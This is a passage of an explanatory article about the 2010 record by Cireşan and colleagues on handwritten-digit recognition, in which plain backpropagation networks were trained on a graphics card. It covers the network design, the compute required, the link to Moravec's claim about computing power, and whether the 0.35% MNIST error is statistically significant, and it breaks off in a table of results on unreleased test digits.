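# The 2010 digit-recognition record of plain backpropagation networks on graphics cards, and what it shows about computing power

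## What were the digit benchmark, the plain network and the claim about computing power?

In March 2010, a team at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, trained ordinary neural networks to read handwritten digits. The best network mislabelled 35 of 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.35%. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used a decades-old learning algorithm, ran it fast on a graphics card and trained the networks on a large supply of deformed images. Their result beat every published method, including far more complex ones. The previous best error rate was 0.39%.

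The result bears on an old dispute about why artificial intelligence progressed so slowly for so long. One answer is the compute-bottleneck thesis, that the methods of past decades were sound but failed mainly because computers were too slow. The result looks like good evidence for the thesis, because an old algorithm set the record once it was run on a faster machine. The strength of that evidence depends on what else had changed since the 1980s.

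### The plain network and how it learns

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The multilayer perceptron, or plain network, arranges simple units in layers. The bottom layer holds the image, which for these digits is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The top layer has ten units, one per digit, and the unit with the largest output gives the network's answer. One or more hidden layers sit between these two. Every unit sends its output to every unit in the layer above.

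Each unit *j* multiplies the outputs *x* of the layer below by the weights *w* on the connections, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed S-shaped curve *f*:

$$a_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad x_j = f(a_j)$$

Without the curve, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, which classifies digits poorly. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) measured a 12% error rate for such a layer in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*.

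Training starts from small random weights. The network processes a labelled image and produces outputs *y*, which the training program compares with the targets *t* that the label prescribes. Half the sum of the squared differences can serve as the error *E*. Backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how much *E* would change if that weight were slightly larger. It begins at the top, where each output unit *k* gets an error signal

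$$\delta_k = (y_k - t_k)\,f'(a_k)$$

in which *f′* is the slope of the curve at that unit's current sum. A hidden unit has no target of its own, so its signal comes from the units it feeds, weighted by the connections to them:

$$\delta_j = f'(a_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

Once every unit has a signal, each weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step:

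$$w_{ji} \leftarrow w_{ji} - \eta\,\delta_j\,x_i$$

The smallest possible example has one input, *x* = 1, one hidden unit that applies tanh, and one output unit that passes its sum on unchanged (so its slope is 1). Both weights are 0.5, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

- Forward: the hidden unit gives tanh(0.5) = 0.462, and the output is 0.5 × 0.462 = 0.231. The error *E* is ½ × (0.231 − 1)² = 0.296.
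- Backward: the output signal is 0.231 − 1 = −0.769. The slope of tanh at the hidden unit is 1 − 0.462² = 0.786, so the hidden signal is 0.786 × 0.5 × (−0.769) = −0.302.
- Update: the upper weight becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.769 × 0.462 = 0.536, and the lower weight becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.302 × 1 = 0.530.

With the new weights, the output rises to 0.260 and the error falls to 0.274. The hidden signal is well under half the size of the output signal, and in a network with many layers, the signal can shrink again at each layer closer to the input.

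The backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass, whereas changing each weight in turn and measuring the error again would take a separate forward pass for every weight. A network with a single hidden layer of 300 units has about 238,000 weights. Online training adjusts the weights after every image, so one epoch (one pass through 60,000 training images) involves some 14 billion weight adjustments. LeCun and colleagues still preferred online training, because many images in a large set resemble one another and averaging over all of them before each adjustment usually makes learning slower.

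Plain backpropagation networks were not new in 2010. Cireşan and colleagues cite work on them by Paul Werbos (1974), Yann LeCun (1985), and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams (1986). LeCun and colleagues trace the core idea to the control theory of the early 1960s. Few people then saw its use for machine learning, and practical successes on hard tasks did not come until the mid-1980s.

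### The benchmark

The digits come from MNIST, a benchmark that LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges had ready by the summer of 1994. They drew on two collections from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which meant one for training and the other for testing. Census Bureau employees had written the training digits, and high-school students had written the test digits. The employees wrote much more neatly, so a system trained on their digits and tested on the students' would have done badly for reasons unrelated to its learning method. The three researchers therefore mixed the two collections, as they explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE*.

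The student collection had 500 writers. The makers put digits by 250 of them in the new training set and digits by the other 250 in the new test set, nearly 30,000 in each, and added census digits to bring each set to 60,000. No writer appears in both sets. The makers scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass at the centre of a 28 by 28 frame.

MNIST's creators then released only 10,000 of the test digits. Yadav and Bottou (2019), who reconstructed the procedure digit by digit in *Cold Case*, suspect that the full set was annoyingly slow to process on the computers of the day. They also found that just 48 census employees wrote the neat half of the released test set, and that classifiers make few errors on it. Most test errors therefore come from the other 5,000 or so digits, which students wrote.

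A score on the training images says little about a system, since a large network can come close to memorising them. Researchers who want to choose between several networks, or decide when to stop training, usually hold back part of the 60,000 as a validation set. The test set ought to come out once, at the end, because a researcher who picks a network by its test score has tuned it to the test. For the gap between the two error rates LeCun and colleagues give a rule of thumb:

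$$E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} \approx k\left(\frac{h}{P}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *P* is the number of training images, *h* is the effective capacity of the system (loosely, how many different patterns it could fit), *α* lies between 0.5 and 1, and *k* is a constant. Big plain networks did better than this rule suggests they would, given that they had a great many weights and only 60,000 images to determine them. A network with 1,000 hidden units made slightly fewer errors than one with 300, and LeCun and colleagues called it something of a mystery that networks with so many weights generalised as well as they did.

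### The records before 2010

Even so, plain networks were far behind in 1998. LeCun and colleagues got 4.5% error with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Using two hidden layers and distorted copies of the training images reduced this to 2.45%.

The usual explanation was that a plain network has no built-in structure specific to images. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt pointed out in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that a plain network scores the same if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way and the network is retrained. A convolutional network does have such structure, because it applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A stroke detector learned in one corner therefore works in all the others. LeNet-5, the best known early convolutional network, had 345,308 connections but only 60,000 adjustable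 weights.

LeCun and colleagues granted that a large enough plain network could, in principle, learn to cope with shifted and distorted digits, but they thought it would need a very large number of training examples. The 2010 experiment more or less tested this idea.

Meanwhile, more specialised designs took the record. Support vector machines, the main rival to neural networks in these years, separate classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. DeCoste and Schölkopf reached an error rate of 0.56% with them in 2002. The last of these designs was a convolutional network whose first layer had already been trained on unlabelled images, which Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues described in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* in 2006.

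| Year | System | Test error | What made it elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | 0.8% | Layers of shared-weight detectors alternated with averaging layers, and the output units compared the result with hand-designed digit shapes. |
| 1998 | Boosted LeNet-4 | 0.7% | It added up the outputs of three convolutional networks, the second and third of which trained on images that the earlier ones had got wrong or disagreed about. |
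| 2002 | Support vector machine of DeCoste and Schölkopf | 0.56% | It straightened slanted digits and trained on shifted copies of the examples nearest the class boundaries. |
| 2003 | Convolutional network of Simard and colleagues | 0.40% | It combined two convolutional layers with elastic, wavy distortions of the training digits. |
| 2006 | Pre-trained convolutional network of Ranzato and colleagues | 0.39% | A separate procedure, which used no labels, set the first layer before backpropagation trained the whole network. |

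Two error rates are cited for the support vector machine. On the MNIST web page, LeCun and colleagues list 0.68% for shifts of one pixel and 0.56% for shifts of two pixels on straightened digits. No entry on that page from 2007 to 2009 is below 0.39%. Each hundredth of a percentage point is one image, so the last step in the table, from 0.40% to 0.39%, is a difference of one image.

Calling the 2003 network "elaborate" is also a little unfair. Simard and colleagues presented it as a simplification, and had dropped many customary refinements after finding they did not help. They suggested that some specialised techniques may have existed only because computers had been slow.

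Their figures for plain networks give this suggestion some support. With 800 hidden units and no distorted images, they got 1.6% error, while the 1998 experiments had got 4.5% from a slightly larger network of the same type. They offered two possible explanations. Hardware had become about 30 times faster, which made hundreds of epochs practical, and they had switched from squared error to cross-entropy, which made training faster. Their data don't show how much each contributed. Small choices in training also matter, since Yadav and Bottou could reproduce 1.6% only when they adjusted the weights after every five images or fewer. With elastic distortions, the 2003 plain network reached 0.7%, and plain networks stayed at that level for the next seven years.

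### Moravec's claim about slow machines

The best-known statement of the compute-bottleneck thesis is in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He claims that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, he writes, yet the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS" (one million instructions per second).

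Moravec argues that the field missed out on thirty years of progress because of money. In the late 1950s, AI laboratories had some of the largest computers in existence. As funding tightened and the number of research groups grew, they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the 1970s they worked on PDP-10 computers with just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought a Vax for $100,000, and by the middle of the decade a single researcher could have a Sun-3 workstation for $10,000, but both machines gave only about 1 MIPS. By 1990 that much power cost $1,000, and the price could not usefully fall further. From then on, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998, and programs that read text, recognised speech and steered cars began to work.

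Character recognition is one of his examples. At around 10 MIPS, good programs for reading print relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and he reports that handwriting recognisers developed similarly. MNIST is therefore a fair but narrow test of his claim.

Moravec credited progress in computer chess to a handful of good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions that machines could search, so he was not saying that hardware does everything. His evidence for the thesis is a correlation over time, in years when much else also changed. LeCun and colleagues, writing the same year as Moravec, credited much the same progress in reading handwriting to cheap, fast machines, large databases and better learning techniques.

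### What would test it

Unlike the historical record, an experiment can separate these causes. It would run an unchanged learning algorithm from the 1980s with more computation, keeping the task, training images and test fixed, and compare its error with that of later methods. If the error levels off well above theirs however long the algorithm trains, slow computers were not the main problem. If it matches theirs, a lack of computation had held the algorithm back, at least on this task.

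Cireşan and colleagues asked whether plain networks with many layers really fail when trained with backpropagation or just need more training time. Finding out on an ordinary processor could take weeks or months, so they used a graphics card. They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than advances in algorithms and software, though they expected the best future methods to combine the two.

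The experiment is not quite an ideal test of the claim about computing power. The deformed images are an obvious second factor, and the elastic kind dates from 2003. If a patient researcher could have run the same training on a machine from 1989 or 1998, then something other than computing speed held back the earlier networks. A fair comparison would also give the newer methods the same graphics card and the same number of epochs. Their scores might improve just as much, and the choice of algorithm would then matter as much as it did before.

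## What did the 2010 team build, and how did it perform?

Cireşan and colleagues trained five plain networks with two to nine hidden layers. They used one desktop computer with a four-core Intel processor, 3 GB of memory and an Nvidia GTX 280, a consumer graphics card. Nearly every setting came from older work. A reader could repeat the experiment from the published description with only a few guesses.

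### The network and its settings

MNIST stores each pixel as a number *p* from 0 to 255 (full ink). The team rescaled these numbers to lie between −1 and 1:

$$x = \frac{p}{127.5} - 1$$

They also enlarged the images from 28 by 28 to 29 by 29 pixels, because an odd width gives an image a central pixel, which made the distortion step simpler to program. The record network therefore has 29 × 29 = 841 inputs. The body of the 2010 paper mentions only the original 784 pixels, but *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) gives 841 for the same network.

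Above the inputs sit five hidden layers of 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 units, and then the ten outputs. Each unit also has a bias, which is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Counting the biases, the number of weights is

$$842\cdot2500 + 2501\cdot2000 + 2001\cdot1500 + 1501\cdot1000 + 1001\cdot500 + 501\cdot10 = 12{,}115{,}010$$

or about 12.1 million, some fifty times as many as in the 1998 network with 300 hidden units. With 784 inputs the total would be 11.97 million, which doesn't match the published 12.11 million. The same sum with 841 inputs also gives the published counts for the other four networks, if one cuts the figures off after the second decimal.

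For the S-shaped curve the team took a scaled hyperbolic tangent from the 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues:

$$f(a) = 1.7159\,\tanh(0.6666\,a)$$

The two constants make *f*(1) almost exactly 1 and *f*(−1) almost exactly −1. In the 2010 paper this curve applies to every unit. The team's later chapter on the same networks, in the handbook edited by Montavon, Orr and Müller (2012), *Neural Networks*, has a different output layer, called softmax, which turns the ten sums into positive numbers that add up to 1:

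$$y_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}}$$

Anyone repeating the experiment would probably do best to follow the chapter, since it reports the same error rates and is more explicit.

Training began from random weights, drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05. It then followed textbook online backpropagation. The team left out momentum, a common refinement that adds part of the previous step to the current one. The learning rate started at 10⁻³ and shrank by a constant factor after each epoch until it reached 10⁻⁶. The 2010 paper doesn't give the factor, but the chapter in Montavon and colleagues does: 0.997. The number of epochs *n* follows from it:

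$$10^{-3}\times 0.997^{\,n} = 10^{-6} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.997} \approx 2300$$

Halfway through such a run, the learning rate is about a thirtieth of its starting value. The team thought the initial weights and the rate of decay didn't matter much, so long as both were sensible.

### New images for every epoch

At the start of every epoch, the program made a new deformed copy of each of the 60,000 training images, and the network trained on the copies. The deformation was set by four numbers and combined an affine change (scaling, plus rotation or a sideways slant) with an elastic one, a smooth random waviness that imitates the unsteadiness of a writer's hand.

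| Setting | What it controls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *β* | Largest angle, to either side, of the rotation or slant | 15°, but 7.5° for the digits 1 and 7 |
| *γ* | Largest stretching or shrinking of width and height, in per cent | 15 to 20 |
| *σ* | Smoothness of the elastic distortion | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| *α* | Strength of the elastic distortion | 36 to 38 |

These changes are fairly strong. A slant of 15° moves the top of a digit sideways, relative to its bottom, by tan 15° = 0.27 of its height, which is more than 5 pixels for a digit 20 pixels tall. With the lower limit for 1 and 7, the shift is less than 3 pixels. The team set that limit because the two digits look alike. A heavily tilted 7 can look like a 1, and the network would then learn from a misleading label.

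The values came from preliminary experiments with small networks. Cireşan and colleagues give ranges for three of the four settings and don't say which values the record network used, so these are among the details that anyone repeating the experiment has to guess.

Over 2,300 epochs the procedure yields about 138 million images, hardly any of them identical. The team used this to explain how a network with 12 million weights could do well on new digits when the benchmark supplies only 60,000 examples. In the abstract of the journal version, *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition*, published that September, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) write that they used the deformed images to avoid overfitting, which is when a network memorises its examples and then fails on others.

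The deformations also let the team validate the network without giving up any training examples. Many researchers hold back 10,000 of the 60,000 training digits for validation. This network trained only on altered copies, so the team used all 60,000 originals as the validation set.

This is a weaker check than a separate set of digits would be. Each original is the source of a couple of thousand training images, so the network has been trained on close variants of every digit in the validation set. A low validation error therefore can't show how well the network handles digits from people whose writing wasn't in the training data. The team needed the validation set only to choose a stopping point without using the test digits, and it does allow that.

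### Five networks, and two error rates for each

| Network | Units in the hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error at best validation | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% | 0.44% |
| 2 | 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| 4 | 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% | 0.32% |
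| 5 | Nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% | 0.43% |

A network's error rate changes as its weights change during training, so the result depends on when it is measured. For the fifth column, the team tested the weights that made the fewest errors on the validation images. The last column gives the lowest test error the network reached at any time.

Network 4 has two scores, 0.35% and 0.32%, but only the first is a proper result. The 0.32% comes from choosing the stopping point by the test score, which tunes the result to the test. It is also biased low, because it is the minimum of many measurements that vary by a few misclassified digits. Cireşan and colleagues report 0.35% as their record and describe 0.32% as the "maximum capacity of the network".

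The team calls network 4 the best of the five because of its test error. They publish no validation errors, so a reader can't check whether validation would have picked the same network.

From network 1 to network 4, each step adds a new and wider layer at the bottom, and the error falls every time. The team concluded that performance "clearly profits" from more layers and more units per layer. But the first four networks grow in both ways at once, so the effect of depth can't be separated from that of size. Only network 5 breaks this pattern. It is much deeper than network 3 and has a third more weights, yet it made 44 errors to network 3's 41. In this one comparison, extra depth did not help by itself, although with one score per network a gap of three digits could easily be chance. It is perhaps more remarkable that plain backpropagation trained nine hidden layers at all, since many researchers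 at the time thought it could not.

In the table, training time grows more slowly than the number of weights. Network 4 has nine times as many weights as network 1 but took only five times as long to train, because large layers use more of a graphics card's capacity than small ones.

### The 35 errors

Cireşan and colleagues show all 35 digits that network 4 got wrong, each with its official label and the network's two highest-scoring answers. Many are ambiguous or badly formed, with missing parts or odd strokes, and a human reader might hesitate over them.

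In seven of the 35 errors, the network confused 4 and 9, in both directions. In four it mistook a 5 for a 3, and in another four it confused 1 and 7, the digits for which the team had reduced the rotation. The second-highest output was correct for 30 of the 35, so the network's top two answers were both wrong on only 5 of the 10,000 images. One of those five is labeled 2, but the network's answers were 1 and then 7.

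So the remaining errors were mostly near misses. This is useful in practice, because a program that reads whole postcodes or amounts can often use the neighbouring digits, or a list of valid codes, to decide between two candidates.

### Why the team needed a graphics card

Online training is hard to speed up because the network updates its weights after each image and uses the new weights on the next. The images must therefore go through one at a time, and only the computations for a single image can run in parallel.

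The team considered several ways of doing this on ordinary processors and rejected them all. Computers sharing the work in a cluster would have to exchange numbers for every image, and the delays between machines are too long for that. The team called splitting the work among the cores of one processor "not easy either". Special processor instructions that handle four numbers at once could give at most a fourfold speed-up, which was too little. The chapter in Montavon and colleagues adds that clusters would have been more practical if the team had adjusted the weights only after a small batch of images, but that would have meant giving up fully online training, which the team wanted to keep.

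The team also mentions memory as an obstacle. The 60,000 images take up almost 50 MB, too much for the small, fast memory on a processor chip, so the processor must keep fetching data from slower memory. The weights were probably a bigger burden than the images. Network 4 has 12.1 million weights, which fill about 48 MB at four bytes each, and online training needs all of them for every image, whereas each image is only 841 numbers.

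A graphics card suits this kind of work because it has many simple cores that carry out the same operation on different numbers, and it can move data to and from its own memory very quickly. The GTX 285, a close relative of the team's card, had 240 cores in 30 groups (Scherer and Behnke, 2009, *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*). Since 2007, programmers had been able to use Nvidia's cards through CUDA, a language much like C.

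For each image, the program went through three stages.

- Forward pass: it cut every weighted sum into pieces of 32 products. A unit in the first hidden layer has 842 inputs, counting the bias, so its sum falls into 27 pieces. The layer has 2,500 units, which makes 67,500 small sums that don't depend on one another. The card worked on these in parallel. A second routine then added up the pieces for each unit and applied the S-shaped curve.
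- Backward pass: it calculated the error signals in much the same way. Here each sum runs over the connections leading out of a unit, so the program needs the table of weights in the other direction, which is slow to read. To get round this, it copied the table in patches of 32 by 32 weights into a small, fast memory on the card and worked on them there.
- Adjustment: once all the error signals were ready, it changed the weights, and each thread (a small strand of the program) took care of 16 of them. For the whole of network 4 that comes to about 757,000 threads per image.

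Programmers usually mix the second and third stages of backpropagation. The team separated them so that more of the work in each could be done in parallel, while keeping the standard arithmetic. The layers still had to be processed one after another. The output layer, with only ten units, was particularly inefficient because the routine that completed its sums occupied about 3% of the card.

Altogether the forward and backward passes ran about 40 times as fast as on the processor.

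The team also sped up the deformations. Deforming the training set once took 93 seconds on the processor, 87 of them for the elastic part. The slowest step in that part was smoothing a field of random shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together. The team moved only this step to the graphics card, which cut the total time to 9 seconds and saved about 54 hours over 2,300 epochs.

### How much computing the record took

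Cireşan and colleagues report more than 10¹⁵ weight updates per trained network. Each image updates every weight once, so for network 4 this implies at least

$$\frac{10^{15}}{12.1\times10^{6}\times 60{,}000} \approx 1400 \text{ epochs}$$

or a little over 80 million images. The decay factor of 0.997 gives a higher figure, about 2,300 epochs and 1.7 × 10¹⁵ updates. The two are compatible, since the team reported only a lower bound.

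The training time supports the higher figure of 2,300 epochs. If these took 114.5 hours, one epoch took about 3 minutes and one image about 3 milliseconds. That is 4.1 billion weight updates per second, just under the peak rate of 5 billion that the team reports. With 1,400 epochs, the average would be only 2.4 billion.

For each image, the program reads the weights in the forward pass, reads most of them again in the backward pass, and then reads and rewrites all of them when it adjusts them, about 185 MB in total. The main forward routine moved data at an average of 115 GB per second. If the other routines were as fast, moving the weights took 1.6 of those 3 milliseconds. The card's fast memory access may therefore have mattered at least as much as its fast arithmetic.

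The 114.5-hour run would have taken about 4,580 hours, or 190 days, on the team's own processor, which ran at a fortieth of the card's speed. (The true figure would be slightly lower, because the card sped up the deformations only tenfold.) Network 1 would have needed 39 days. All five networks together took 15 days on the card and would have taken more than a year and a half on the processor. A single long run was therefore conceivable without a graphics card, but trying five designs one after another was hardly realistic.

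The factor of 40 depends on the processor program used for comparison, and the team gives no details of it. If that program used only one of the four cores and none of the special instructions, a careful programmer could have narrowed the gap.

Networks with up to 12 million weights got below 1% error after 20 to 30 epochs, which took less than two hours on a graphics card and would have taken about three days on the processor. Most of network 4's training time, about 112 hours, went into lowering its error from just under 1% to 0.35%.

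A recent small-scale repeat by cybertronai used the same ingredients in a much smaller network and reached 1.17% error in about 80 seconds on a laptop, which shows that the early progress now takes little computing time. The error was still falling when training stopped.

### Earlier networks on graphics cards

Neural networks had run on graphics cards since at least 2004. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a plain network to find text in images, and a consumer card ran it about 20 times as fast as the processor did. The network had only 30 units in each hidden layer, and they did not train it on the card. Running a network is a much easier problem than training it, because the weights stay fixed and the program can process many inputs together in one big multiplication. According to a survey by Gauntt (2010), Rolfes also sped up plain networks in 2004 with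 fast matrix routines for graphics cards.

A 2005 experiment came close to the 2010 one. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained a plain network with one hidden layer on MNIST, using a graphics card. They used online training, as Cireşan and colleagues did later, and their program generated extra examples by shifting and rotating the digits. Steinkraus and Simard had also worked on the 2003 paper that introduced the elastic distortions.

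CUDA didn't exist yet, so they had to write the calculation as a series of drawing operations. Their program stored the weights as images, then instructed the card to draw rectangles whose pixel colours were the results. Training needed about twenty small drawing programs. With 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia card was 3.3 times as fast as their basic processor program. An ATI card was seven times as fast, but it calculated with fewer digits of precision, and the trained network made about twice as many errors.

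When Steinkraus and colleagues used Intel's optimised mathematics library, their processor program ran 2.2 times as fast as the basic version, so the Nvidia card was only 1.5 times as fast as the optimised program. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, found a similar pattern for convolutional networks. Their graphics card gave a speed-up of 3.1 to 4.1, but better processor code alone gave 2.4 to 3.0. Both results are reasons to treat the later factor of 40 with some caution.

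Graphics cards were much faster by 2010 than in 2005. The processor in the 2005 tests trained the network with 1,000 hidden units on 89 images per second. The Nvidia card was about three times as fast, so it trained the same network on about 290. That is about 230 million weight updates per second, roughly a twentieth of the peak rate in 2010. At the 2005 speed, 10¹⁵ updates would have taken about 50 days.

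Scherer and Behnke reported larger speed-ups than the 2010 team, three months earlier. Using CUDA, they trained convolutional networks 95 to 115 times as fast as a single-threaded program on a processor. They achieved this by assigning each training image to a different part of the card and adjusting the weights after each small batch, which online training rules out. Their networks reached 8.6% error on NORB, a benchmark of stereo images of objects. They aimed to make networks for large photographs feasible.

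The 2010 team used existing techniques, most of which Steinkraus and colleagues had already combined, but on a larger scale. Their largest network had fifteen times as many weights as the largest of 2005 and five hidden layers instead of one, and they trained it for thousands of epochs on images deformed both elastically and affinely. Earlier work on graphics cards had mainly measured speed, while Cireşan and colleagues used the speed to improve accuracy.

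Schmidhuber has since stressed a different novelty. In *2011*, an essay on his laboratory's history, Schmidhuber (2021) writes that the experiment proved that deep networks do not need unsupervised pre-training, and recalls that a reviewer called it a "wake-up call to the machine learning community". He was one of the four authors, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance. But the training procedure supports his narrower claim about pre-training, at least for these digits, because all five networks started from random weights and the team trained them using only backpropagation on labelled images.

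## Was the new record a real improvement?

Cireşan and colleagues call their 0.35% error rate "significantly better" than the 0.39% of Ranzato and colleagues and the 0.40% of Simard and colleagues. They report no statistical test, so they may have meant "significantly" loosely. In the statistical sense, it would mean that luck alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Their network made 35 errors, compared with 39 for the previous record.

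### Four digits out of 10,000

A test set is a sample. On another 10,000 digits from the same kinds of writers, the same network would make a somewhat different number of errors. If it misreads each digit with a small probability *p*, the number of errors in *n* digits has a standard deviation of about √(*np*), and the observed count is the natural estimate of *np*. A score of 35 errors therefore has a standard error of √35, or about 6. For the difference between two independent scores, the variances add up:

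$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{35+39} \approx 8.6$$

The gap of four errors is less than half a standard error, and by convention a gap must reach about two standard errors to count as a real difference. Two equally good networks would differ by four or more errors in roughly two out of three comparisons. To beat 39 errors convincingly, the plain network would have needed 23 or fewer. Even if the true error rates were exactly 0.35% and 0.39%, it would take about 185,000 test digits for the gap to reach two standard errors.

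Researchers had known about this problem since the benchmark's early days. LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty of their 1998 error rates at about 0.1 percentage points, or ten test digits, which is one standard error for a system with 1% error. Their two best systems, boosted LeNet-4 at 0.7% and LeNet-5 at 0.8%, were too close to rank confidently. At the new record's error rate of 0.35%, the standard error is smaller, about 0.06 points, but still more than the 0.04 points between the old record and the new one.

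By contrast, the new network made 35 fewer errors than the best earlier plain network, which made 70 (an error rate of 0.70%). The standard error of this difference is √105, or about 10.2, so the difference is more than three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand comparisons.

### Comparing the networks digit by digit

This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of digits. In fact all the networks read the same 10,000, and a badly written digit tends to be hard for all of them. McNemar's test takes this into account by leaving out every digit that both systems got right or both got wrong. Let *b* be the number of digits that only the older system misread, and *c* the number that only the newer one misread. If the two are equally good, *b* and *c* should be about equal, like heads and tails. The test statistic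 is

$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and for equally good systems it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, compared five such tests. He advised against the simple comparison of two error rates, and found McNemar's to be the only acceptable test for algorithms that researchers can afford to run just once. That is a fair description of a network that takes 114.5 hours to train.

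The test requires a list of the digits that each network misread. Cireşan and colleagues show the 35 that theirs misread, but for the older network there is only a total, 0.39% or 39 digits. The missing list can't change the conclusion, because the difference *b* − *c* is 4 however much the two sets of errors overlap, and only the sum *b* + *c* is unknown. The most favourable case for the new network is that all 35 of its errors are among the older network's 39. Then *b* is 4, *c* is 0 and the statistic is 9/4 = 2.25, which is still too low to be significant.

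The same bounds apply to the other comparisons:

| Earlier system | Errors | Gap to 35 | Gap in standard errors | Lowest and highest possible McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained convolutional network, 2006 | 39 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.3 |
| Convolutional network, 2003 | 40 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 3.2 |
| Support vector machine, 2002 | 56 | 21 | 2.2 | 4.4 to 19 |
| Plain network, 2003 | 70 | 35 | 3.4 | 11 to 33 |

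Neither convolutional network can reach 3.84, while the support vector machine and the older plain network exceed it in every case.

A remark by Yadav and Bottou seems to contradict this. They write that four additional errors in 10,000 are enough to call one classifier worse than another, which happens to be exactly the gap between 0.35% and 0.39%. They use a more lenient version of the test, without the −1 and in one direction only:

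$$b-c \ge 1.7\sqrt{b+c}$$

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 0, the condition holds, since 4 is more than 3.4. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, it fails. Their remark is therefore true only if the better classifier makes no errors that the other avoids. Even then, the result is like getting four heads in four coin tosses, which happens one time in 16, or about 6%.

### Luck in training

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, whereas the dispute is about methods of training them. Dietterich points out that changing the starting weights can lead backpropagation to produce a rather different network. The test doesn't measure this variation, so he recommends it only where one can assume the variation is small.

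Error counts on MNIST can vary by more than the four digits that separated the new record from the old one, even when the network design stays the same. In *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, An, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained the same convolutional network 30 times from different random starts and tested each one repeatedly between epochs 50 and 150. On average, a network made 23 errors at its best moment in that period and 41 at its worst. In *Flat oceans* (2026), three runs of another convolutional network made between 44 and 55 errors at the same stage of training.

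The 2010 team published a single run for each of its five designs. The learning rate was tiny by the end of training, so the scores probably fluctuated less than those of An and colleagues. But the record network's own two scores, 35 and 32 errors, differ by almost as much as the old and new records. Only one of the five networks beat the old record of 39 errors, and a second run of that network might not have beaten it.

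### Wrong labels in the test set

Some of the 35 errors may be due to wrong labels in the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known test sets for wrong labels. For MNIST, they used a small convolutional network, applied only to digits it had not trained on, to flag the 100 test digits whose labels seemed least plausible. Five crowd workers then looked at each one.

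For 15 digits, fewer than three of the five workers agreed with the official label. A majority preferred the algorithm's suggestion for ten of these and saw neither digit for three, while the remaining two had no majority. That is 0.15% of the 10,000 test digits, the lowest label-error rate of the ten test sets (ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had 5.83%). The true number could be higher, because the workers saw only the flagged digits, or lower, because Northcutt and colleagues concede that their workers sometimes approved a wrong correction.

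A perfect reader would thus have an error rate of about 0.1% on MNIST, or perhaps a little higher, depending on what counts as the right answer for the illegible digits. This matters when the record is 0.35%, because up to 15 of the 35 errors could be due to the labels.

Wrong labels matter less for the comparison with older systems, because they counted against those systems too, and errors that two systems share don't affect the result of McNemar's test. Similarly, Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the models in their two case studies, ImageNet and a smaller photograph collection called CIFAR-10.

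### Years of reuse

Hundreds of publications have reported scores on the same 10,000 digits, so the field may have tuned its methods to them. Yadav and Bottou could measure this because their reconstruction included the 50,000 unreleased test digits. They trained a range of systems on the usual training set, in most cases without deformed images, and tested them on both groups of digits.

| System | Error on the released 10,000 | Error on the other 50,000 |
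|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (copies the label of the most similar training digits) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Plain network with 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18, a modern convolutional network | 0.41% | 0.51% |
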